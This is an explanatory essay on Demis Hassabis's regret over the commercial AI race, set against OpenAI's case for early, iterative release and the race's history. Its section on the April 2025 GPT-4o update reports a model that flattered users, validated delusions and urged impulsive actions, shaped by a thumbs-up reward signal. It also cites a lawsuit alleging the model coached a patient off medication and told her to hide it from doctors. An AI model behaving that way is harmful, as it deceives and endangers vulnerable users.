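# Demis Hassabis's regret that ChatGPT turned AI into a commercial race

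## What Hassabis said, and the path he would have preferred

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that if he had had his way, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more science with it. He was looking back on OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the commercial competition that followed. When the YouTube interviewer Cleo Abram read the remark back to him in April 2026, he gave a much longer answer. He described the path he would have preferred, why things went differently, and what people had gained anyway.

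Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, came to AI from that field, and Google bought his company, DeepMind, in 2014, according to The Singju Post. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo became the first to beat a world champion at the board game Go. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) records that in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. Since 2021 he has also led Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, founded to build on AlphaFold. After ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI group, Google Brain, and from April 2023 Hassabis ran the combined Google DeepMind, including its consumer products. He made nearly all his comments about the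 race while running one of the competitors. He stepped down in August 2026 to concentrate on Isomorphic, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay on the company's history.

His argument depends on the kind of AI involved. AlphaFold is a narrow system, built for one kind of task. ChatGPT runs on a general model, which is trained on very broad data and can be used for many tasks. Google's Gemini is another general model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would go further. Hassabis told the podcast 20VC that he defines it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has" (Versolexis, *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*). He has worked towards AGI for most of his life.

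### One remark, two interviews

In the transcript on Versolexis, a website that posts interviews, Abram reads out a quotation from Hassabis, which she credits to the Guardian the year before, saying that he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". Crouse (2025) had covered the Guardian interview in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, published on the technology site eWeek on 5 August 2025, which includes some context that later versions left out. Hassabis had also said that leading laboratories had systems comparable to ChatGPT before its release, but held them back because of flaws such as hallucinations, the fluent false statements that these models produce. He thought that nobody, including OpenAI, had fully understood how much value people would get from the systems despite those flaws. So while he wished the technology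 had been held back longer, he also admitted that the laboratories that waited had misjudged its value, and he took this as a lesson in how "you can be a bit too close to your own technology".

Abram's interview came out on 7 April 2026. She began by describing how events looked from outside: DeepMind sold itself to Google for the freedom to do science, ChatGPT appeared, Google declared a "code red", and Hassabis found himself in charge of consumer products he had spent little time on before. She then asked what had been gained and lost in the change. Hassabis agreed that it had felt that way from the inside. He neither repeated nor withdrew the line about cancer, and went on to describe the plan behind it.

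### A slow track and a fast one

Hassabis said he wanted AI to improve health and speed up scientific discovery, because even the best scientists need help finding insights in the amount of data they now have. He thought AGI might be the most transformative technology in human history, so he would have liked people to approach the last stages of building it carefully and by the scientific method. Ideally, the best scientists would have collaborated in a "CERN-like effort", a reference to the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund and share, and would have made sure they understood each step. He said this might have taken a decade or even two longer.

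On the path Hassabis preferred, people would have benefited from AI while work on AGI continued. Researchers could have used the general algorithms from that work to build systems that each served a single purpose. He imagined many AlphaFolds and many companies like Isomorphic, which might have produced advances such as cures for cancer, new energy sources and new materials.

Hassabis told much the same story to Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, in a conversation that McDowell (2026), a producer at the university's business school, published on 18 June. He put the delay at perhaps ten years. He also said that AlphaFold uses many of the ideas behind general-purpose systems but specialises them to proteins, which makes clearer how the slow track would have contributed to the fast one. He said this had been his vision because DeepMind was already working this way. The record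 supports him on the narrow systems. DeepMind began the AlphaFold project as soon as the team returned from the AlphaGo match in Seoul, and later put the predicted shapes of some 200 million proteins online for free, so he did not invent this half of the plan after 2022 to explain why a rival had released a product first. The shared international half has no such history, since DeepMind's scientists worked for a private company that later became part of Google.

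The plan is attractive mostly because it pairs a slowdown on AGI with continued use of narrow AI. A slowdown alone has a serious drawback: if AGI would cure diseases, people die every year it is delayed. Hassabis replies that much of the benefit doesn't require general intelligence. AlphaFold only predicts protein structures, and by his count more than three million scientists use it. If enough of the important problems in medicine and energy resemble protein structure prediction, society could take its time over AGI, the system it understands least, and still get much of what it hopes for from AI.

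In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis argued for caution because the stakes were high and so much was uncertain. He wrote that advances at the frontier were outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology and that even the experts disagreed about what would happen next. He had also agreed, on 20VC, with a warning the host attributed to the physicist Stephen Hawking, that humanity has to get AI right because it might not get another chance. If that is true of AGI, the usual commercial practice of releasing a product and fixing it after complaints is a poor fit, because it relies on early failures being survivable.

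Hassabis told Abram that he worries people will use AI for harm, and that AI systems will go off the rails as they become more capable and act more on their own. Narrow systems would also have reduced the second danger more than the first. A protein predictor is unlikely to go off the rails because it does not carry out tasks in the world. But a narrow system that can identify toxic molecules might be as useful for making poisons as for developing drugs, so a world of narrow systems like AlphaFold would still have needed some safeguards.

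At Stanford, Hassabis compared the position of the leading laboratories to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by acting alone although all would do better by cooperating. A laboratory that spends extra months making a system safe falls behind one that releases it sooner, so every laboratory has a reason to hurry, including those that would rather not. A single project would remove the rivals and much of the reason to hurry. Hassabis said this was what he would have done if he "could have waved a magic wand", but he did not say how anyone could have persuaded companies and governments to join such a project or stay in it.

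This plan has a weakness that shows in his own remarks on 20VC, recorded the same spring. Speaking about what AGI would do for scientific discovery and finding cures, he said, "I think we need that kind of technology." If medicine needs AGI, then narrow systems would have delivered less in the meantime, and a delay of one or two decades starts to look more harmful. The two views are compatible, since narrow systems may be enough for some diseases while the rest have to wait for AGI. But the harm from a delay depends on which diseases fall into each group, and Hassabis has offered no estimate of that.

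### What happened instead

Hassabis attributed the departure from his ideal to a scientific surprise. He and his colleagues had thought AI would need one to three more breakthroughs before it could handle language, concepts and abstraction. But transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers invented, turned out to be nearly enough, needing only some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on top.

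He went into more detail with Levin, explaining that a system could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. He called this probably the only thing on the scientific side that had surprised him in fifteen years. His possible explanations were that language may carry more information about the world than linguists supposed, and that the human testers who approve or reject a model's answers may pass on a little of their own experience each time. Once systems could learn language this way, companies could improve the product with engineering and money.

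虎嗅网 gives a less flattering account, in which Hassabis looked down on language models and stayed with reinforcement learning, while Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, bet successfully on transformers. The two accounts agree that Hassabis did not expect AI to master language so soon, but differ over whether he should have. Someone who had bet on reinforcement learning would have more than one reason to prefer a slower, more scientific path.

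Hassabis was generous about the release itself. He told Abram that DeepMind and other leading laboratories had been "playing around" with the same technology, but "fair play to OpenAI", who scaled it up and put it out. He believed that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as something of a research experiment and that nobody had foreseen how fast it would spread. People who build such a system spend their days looking at its faults, but users found that a program which sometimes made things up could still summarise a document or help them brainstorm.

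Hassabis said the downside was that everyone is now locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", with the rivalry between the United States and China on top of it. At Stanford he said the race was close to life or death for the companies and might be the most intense ever in any industry. He added that he had feared something like it for ten or fifteen years.

He then listed several benefits for Abram. Progress is much faster, including on the good uses of AI. The public can use technology only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, so people get a sense of what it can and cannot do. Society adjusts gradually, when it might otherwise have gone from no AGI to AGI in a day. Developers also learn things about their systems from millions of users that no amount of in-house testing would have shown them.

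The last two of these count against his own plan. If scientists had kept their general systems inside a shared laboratory until they understood them, the systems would have reached the public suddenly, which he thinks society should avoid, and without millions of users having tested them for faults. Narrow systems would not have made up for this, since a biologist who looks up the shape of a protein learns very little about dealing with a general model. Hassabis did not try to judge whether the gains outweighed the losses. He said that there were positives and negatives, that this was not the way he had dreamed of, and that he was a pragmatic engineer as well as a scientist: "We have to deal with the world as we find it".

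### How a "maybe" became a cure

The remark about cancer in the Guardian interview at first attracted relatively little notice. Crouse gave it a single sentence and took the headline from Hassabis's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution. PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims saying AGI could be here* led with the same comparison and his forecast for AGI. Abram later quoted the remark, which brought it back into circulation, and many reports then merged the two interviews.

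For example, a post on Damus, a social media app, claims that the head of Google DeepMind admitted that, had the decision been his, "we would've cured cancer before anyone ever used ChatGPT". It then presents the Guardian quote as his answer in "a new interview". Its other details (the code red, the three million scientists, the prediction that almost every new drug will involve AlphaFold) match his conversation with Abram, but in that conversation Abram spoke the quoted words, which were already eight months old.

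The misdating matters less than the omission of "maybe" and "or something like that". Hassabis had offered a cancer cure as a loose example of what more time in the laboratory might have brought. The post presents it as a certainty and gives it a date, which is unrealistic on the actual timeline. AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, but Hassabis told Abram that a drug takes about ten years to develop on average, that only about one in ten gets through all the clinical stages, and that some of the drugs AlphaFold had helped with were by then in trials. A more charitable reader could point out that in his preferred world the public would have met chatbots much later, perhaps in the 2030s, which leaves more room for a cure to come first, though he said only that it might have.

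His later comments fit the modest version. At Stanford he complained that the field talks about curing cancer hypothetically when it ought to "actually cure cancer", and said there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), an October 2026 summary of a Wall Street Journal profile, quotes him describing the obstacles to a cure as "hard things, but not impossible things". Since he talks about curing cancer as work still to do, it would be odd to read him as regretting the loss of a cure that was within reach in 2022.

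"Regret" may not be the right word. Hassabis did not use it in his answer to Abram, and people mostly regret things they have done, whereas the decision to release ChatGPT was OpenAI's. He did not call the release a mistake, and he praised the company for it. He sounds more disappointed by circumstances. He told Levin that the technology itself had gone amazingly well, perhaps better than he had imagined twenty years earlier, but that the environment around it was far from ideal. He also concluded that researchers on his own side had been too close to the technology to see its uses, which if anything suggests regret at missing those uses rather than at the commercial race.

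Still, his regret seems to be more than a passing feeling. He described the same lost alternative in August 2025, in April 2026 and again at Stanford, and in his July essay he asked for "the time and space" to get the next step right. In that essay he also proposed a standards body to restore some of the care he thinks the race has taken away. It would test the most advanced models before release and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories that make them.

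As head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis also took part in the race. On 20VC he explained with evident satisfaction how the group had pooled its people and computing power and worked "almost like a startup" to get back to the frontier. A sceptic will say that he has every reason to wish the race had never started, since his company fell behind early, and that he joined it readily. Hassabis told Abram that he tries to advance the frontier while deploying the technology as responsibly as he can. The two accounts are compatible, and neither settles whether the slower path would have been better. "Regret" is a fair short label if it means that he would have chosen another path and says so, but it is misleading if it suggests that he thinks the public gained nothing from this one.

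### A decade or two, set beside his forecasts

The size of the delay is easier to judge against the dates when Hassabis expects AGI, which have been getting closer. Around the time of the Guardian interview, PC Gamer reported his forecast as five to ten years. In early April 2026, he told 20VC there was a very good chance of AGI within five years (the date comes from The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026)). At Stanford he said about 2030, give or take a year (the automated transcript prints the year as "20, 30"). The October profile (credited to the Journal's Ben Cohen by InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026)) gives two to three years, down from the three to five he had given earlier in 2026. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree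 about some of his earlier figures, so it is less certain how much his forecast shortened each time than that it shortened overall.

| When | Where | Forecast for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind's founding | About 20 years | About 2030 |
| August 2025 | The Guardian | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | 20VC | Very good chance within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 (publication) | Stanford | About 2030, plus or minus one year | 2029 to 2031 |
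| October 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

If Hassabis's October forecast is right and the careful path would have taken ten to twenty years longer than the actual one, AGI would have arrived between 2038 and 2049. By his figures, researchers and governments would have had at least twelve years from October 2026 to prepare, instead of the two or three he now gives them. People would also have waited ten to twenty years longer for whatever AGI can do that narrow systems cannot. Both estimates are rough, because he gave the delay as a guess in conversation and halved the top of the range between April and June.

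Hassabis wanted AGI to take until the 2040s, but since 2010 he had been predicting it for around 2030. DeepMind's founders had reached their estimate of roughly twenty years by extrapolating from the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, and his co-founder Shane Legg published predictions on a blog. In April 2026 Hassabis thought the field was "pretty much on track", and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reported that his assessment had not changed since 2010. The most ferocious competition he had ever seen had therefore brought AGI no closer than he expected when almost nobody was working on it. The race may still have made a difference, because the forecast depended on ever more computing power, and competing companies have paid for a great deal of it since 2022.

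## The case for releasing AI early

Most of the benefits Hassabis listed for Abram are also OpenAI's reasons for releasing its systems. The company calls its policy iterative deployment. It releases each model to the public while the model is still flawed, watches how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. In *Ten years* (2025), an essay marking OpenAI's anniversary, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the policy was controversial at first but had been "one of our best decisions ever".

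OpenAI's case for releasing AI early grew out of a more cautious decision in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a much weaker ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to picture AGI as a sudden event that would separate toy systems from world-changing ones. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities warranted. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, in which developers make each system safe by learning from the one before.

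Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually, so the cautious decision was already a case of iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can release AI in steps and still leave months between them for study, which is slower than the pace since 2022.

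### Why release an unfinished system?

OpenAI makes four arguments for releasing AI early, and Hassabis accepts a version of each. The one he put most strongly to Abram is about testing. A company has few testers, and they have some expectations of how people will behave, whereas millions of users bring purposes and moods that nobody planned for. Wider use also exposes rarer faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a team that tries ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a billion real conversations will produce it about a thousand times.

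Releasing AI early also gives society time to adjust. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, argues that a gradual transition lets people and institutions experience the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI wanted to avoid humanity having only one chance to get things right. Hassabis expressed the same fear on 20VC, but he saw it as a reason for care in the laboratory, while OpenAI saw it as a reason to make many small mistakes in public before anyone could make a large one. By the time he spoke to Abram, Hassabis had moved some way towards OpenAI's view.

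A third argument is that wide access keeps power from concentrating. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants as many people as possible to have general AI. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise rejects a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability. Hassabis agrees that access "democratizes AI". But using ChatGPT gives people no say in how OpenAI trains it or when the company replaces it. Altman accepts that access is not enough and that democratic processes should settle the key decisions. Hassabis's shared laboratory might have given governments more say than they have now, but ordinary people much less AI to use.

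Finally, early release speeds up progress. Customers bring in revenue, and revenue attracts investors, who pay for more chips and researchers. Users also show the company what to improve. Hassabis counts this speed as a gain, although it is also what he regrets about the race. In 2023, OpenAI named "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might lead it to change its plans for continuous deployment.

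Speed also makes gradual adjustment harder, because releasing AI in steps helps people adapt only if there is time between the steps. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), pointed out that a company that took its own argument seriously would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI was moving much faster than that. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the case for gradual release to defend the actual schedule, though it doesn't weaken the case itself.

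The two sides are closer on the final stages of AGI development than on the release of ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI says in its safety statement that it may limit some future models to trusted users or secure settings, or release only what an AI has developed, not the AI itself. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Hassabis also wanted the greatest care in the final stages. They disagree over whether a chatbot like ChatGPT was weak enough to justify releasing it to learn from public use, and over whether a company can slow down later, once it has investors and rivals.

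### The overhang argument

Another OpenAI argument bears directly on Hassabis's wish to keep AI in the laboratory for longer. In the version of *Planning for AGI and beyond* on the forum LessWrong, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and for progress beyond it to be slow, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is unused capacity. If developers hold models back while chips and algorithms keep improving, whoever finally builds or releases one can use several years of improvements at once, and everyone else has to cope with the result.

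Suppose, using invented numbers, that better chips and algorithms each year quadruple what developers can do with a given budget. If developers release AI yearly, the public sees a fourfold improvement each time. If they wait four years and then use all the accumulated gains, the public sees a 256-fold improvement at once.

The usual reply is that the rate of improvement is not fixed, because early release attracts money that pays for chips and research. Without the race, there would be less progress to hold back. Suppose AI in that world improved by a factor of only 1.5 each year.

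| Yearly improvement | Jump with yearly releases | Jump after four years' wait | Jump after ten years' wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 times | 256 times | About 1 million times |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | About 5 times | About 58 times |

At the slower rate, a four-year wait ends in a jump only slightly larger than the one the racing world makes every year. A ten-year wait, the shorter of the two delays Hassabis mentioned, ends in a jump of about 58 times, or nearly three years of the racing world's growth at once. The overhang would still be a problem for his plan, but a far smaller one than in the top row.

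Nobody knows how much of the progress since 2022 depended on the money, so it is unclear which row is closer to reality. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about fortyfold a year, but that figure comes from the years of the race, so it cannot show how fast costs would have fallen without one.

OpenAI has also made its own argument harder to believe. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Garrison Lovely objected that Altman could not consistently warn of an overhang while pushing for a much larger supply of chips. Lovely later added in a comment on the essay's LessWrong copy that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Another commenter replied that Lovely had misunderstood what "fast" and "slow" takeoff mean. A reasonable defence along these lines is that spending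 on chips now brings powerful systems sooner but leaves less room for a sudden surge in spending later. This works only if spending eventually reaches a limit, and a company that keeps adding chips moves that limit further away.

It also matters whether developers stop building or only stop releasing. Hassabis's scientists would have gone on building stronger general systems and studying each one, so only people outside the laboratory would have faced a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI has written that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, and scientists in a closed laboratory can do that too.

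### The flattering update

An OpenAI mistake from April 2025 is a good test of the claim that users find what testers miss, because both the company and journalists documented it in detail. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

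The fault came partly from user feedback. Late in training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

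OpenAI's new version did well on the company's fixed sets of test questions. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. These users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the New York Times. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and staff had opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its written rules for model behaviour warned against it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to users' preference than to its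 testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Willison (2025) highlighted a similar joke on Reddit that ChatGPT had praised lavishly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described reports of the model supporting delusions. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full withdrawal, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

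That is quick, and it supports Hassabis's point about millions of users. It is weaker evidence that in-house testing could not have caught the fault, since OpenAI's own testers had noticed something and a suitable kind of test already existed elsewhere. The users in the A/B test had not helped much either, because they liked the flattery. The public corrected the mistake only when the audience was large enough to include many people who found the flattery ridiculous and said so online.

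People who enjoyed the sycophancy had no reason to complain, and for them the correction took much longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman had been receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

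The Times journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Not all of these cases were due to the April update, and the count can't be used to tell how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway. Families are still bringing lawsuits. In one from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan allege that before she died, GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medication and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits the same month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, but if even some are true, much of the harm from learning in public fell on people who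 had never agreed to be testers.

A smaller trial could have found some of these harms. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its language model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later ran a month-long study of 981 people, which found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

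The rarest cases are harder to find this way. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. At that rate, a trial of 981 people has only about an even chance of including even one such person. OpenAI therefore needed a great many conversations to study these symptoms, though the estimate doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused them. It didn't need to ship an update to everyone over two days to get those conversations. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI proposed having volunteers try some models before launch, testing for sycophancy, and adopting a rule that bad behaviour can block a release.

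### Has the public adapted?

Use of AI has spread in steps. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) puts the share of American adults who use ChatGPT at 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026, though a change in the question makes the last rise less certain. The latest figure is 61% among adults under 30 and 19% among those 65 and over. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University poll from May, found that 65% of adults had used any language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. On either estimate, tens of millions of people have had practice with general models that they would not have had under Hassabis's plan.

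People have learned little about how chatbots work from using them. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed a survey from August 2025 in which only 28% of American adults correctly answered that a chatbot guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, at 27%. This mistake matters because someone who believes that ChatGPT retrieves stored facts has less reason to check its answers.

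Users do seem to have learned something about themselves. In the Elon poll, 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts. Only 15% of adults were confident that most people would use AI appropriately, while half were not. These answers could reflect a failure to adapt or a fairly realistic view of a new habit, and I doubt we can tell which from the poll.

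Familiarity has not made people more optimistic, either. Good Morning America reported a Pew finding that 40% of Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, while 16% expect a positive one. Pew also found that 63% think AI is moving too fast. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults, who use ChatGPT most, are the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Their use may not be the cause of their pessimism, since they also have more of their working lives ahead of them. Still, OpenAI wanted people to form their own judgments from experience, and many have concluded that AI should slow down.

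Hassabis still finds the gradual approach useful. In May 2026 he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*) that the coming year of AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. But he also called Anthropic's powerful Mythos model a warning shot, and Axios wrote that it had caught businesses and governments off guard. By then ChatGPT had been public for three and a half years. If each new model still surprises the institutions that are meant to be adjusting, either the advances between releases are too large or the releases are too close together.

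### Would lawmakers have acted without ChatGPT?

Releasing AI to the public probably helped show lawmakers what they were regulating. They had started work on AI before most voters had tried a chatbot. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and by September 2022 OpenAI was arguing to European officials that the law should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high risk. But the European Parliament gave foundation models, the large general systems behind chatbots, their own category only in the version it approved in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

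The American record supports OpenAI's argument less. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it. In Pew's survey, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). Years of public use had created demand for rules, but a fairly basic one, an order requiring developers to test new models before release, was still only a possibility when Hassabis spoke to Axios in May 2026.

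A government that moves this slowly on systems half its adults use might have done even less about systems kept in a laboratory. Under Hassabis's plan, though, governments would not have needed pressure from voters to get involved, because they would have funded and overseen a project modelled on CERN from the start. They would first have had to believe that AGI was worth a shared project on that scale, and before ChatGPT came out in 2022, they had not seen the product that persuaded most people to take AGI seriously.

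## Did ChatGPT start the race?

Hassabis complained to Abram about the commercial pressure to release products and win customers. ChatGPT started that competition, or at least turned a minor one into a central business of several of the world's largest companies. But OpenAI released ChatGPT as part of an older rivalry between a few companies to build AGI first, which goes back at least to the sale of DeepMind in 2014.

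### Why DeepMind sold itself to Google

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby (2026) based *The Infinity Machine*, his history of DeepMind, on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and interviews with his critics and rivals. By his account, DeepMind struggled to find investors who would fund research without a planned product. In an interview published as *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby said that Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, bought half the company for $2 million at the start. As DeepMind asked for larger sums, the firm's partners wanted to know what it would sell. Hassabis thought this missed the point, since AGI would change every product. Founders Fund then backed out of leading the third round of investment at the last minute. According to *Book review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's book, Thiel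 had decided by late 2012 that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream.

Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all tried to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of the same book, puts the price Google paid at $650 million, though other reports put it at about $500 million. Google let DeepMind stay in London and work on more or less what it liked. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said he knew he was "sort of underselling", but he cared more about the mission, and Google had enormous computing power. Mallaby told Ferriss that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next ten years.

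Hassabis had escaped commercial pressure by joining Google, which was rich enough not to need a product from him. DeepMind developed AlphaFold under that protection, but the protection depended on nobody threatening Google's own business.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, and may have prompted Google's interest by boasting about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He took the rejection of his own bid badly. A year later he was discussing a rival laboratory with Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. Their emails became public when Musk sued OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives* compiles them in order on LessWrong.

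On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". By November they were deciding how much money to announce. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to say $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook.

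DeepMind did not welcome OpenAI. In an email published in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman warned that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning, whichever company succeeded. Three months after Brockman wrote that, Musk asked for a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

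Musk told a similar story in court in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that OpenAI essentially came out of an argument in which Page called him a "specieist" for putting human survival above that of AI. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he had wanted a "counterpoint" to a company with all the money, computers and talent. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that he was by then seeking up to $134 billion in damages, which gave him a reason to make the founding sound noble. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims. The emails are better evidence of motive than the testimony, because Musk and Altman weren't trying to win a lawsuit when they wrote them. Altman already named Google as the company to beat in his first message.

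Hassabis has also given a slightly different origin for the race. He told Fortune that AlphaGo's victory in 2016 fired "the starting gun for the modern AI era", and that OpenAI's founders watched the match and wanted a part in what came next. The match may well have intensified the rivalry, but it can't have led to OpenAI's founding, which was announced in December 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul.

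According to Mallaby, Hassabis also felt betrayed. He had hoped to gather the best AI developers into one team. Musk and Reid Hoffman, another early backer of OpenAI, had attended a DeepMind safety meeting and heard the company's plans before supporting a competitor.

### What it cost to compete

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its founders changed their plans when they worked out what the computers would cost. OpenAI (2024) published many of the relevant emails in its dispute with Musk. In June 2017, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told Musk that Google's extra machines had previously only let it run more experiments at once, so a university laboratory could still compete. By then, researchers could join hundreds of chips together to run a single experiment a hundred times larger. Sutskever thought the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

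A month later he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, compared with OpenAI's 600. He asked for 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus running costs, and wanted OpenAI eventually to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He believed that developers could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, and he expected convincing chatbots within three years. His prediction was about two years early, but at least one laboratory expected something like ChatGPT long before it appeared.

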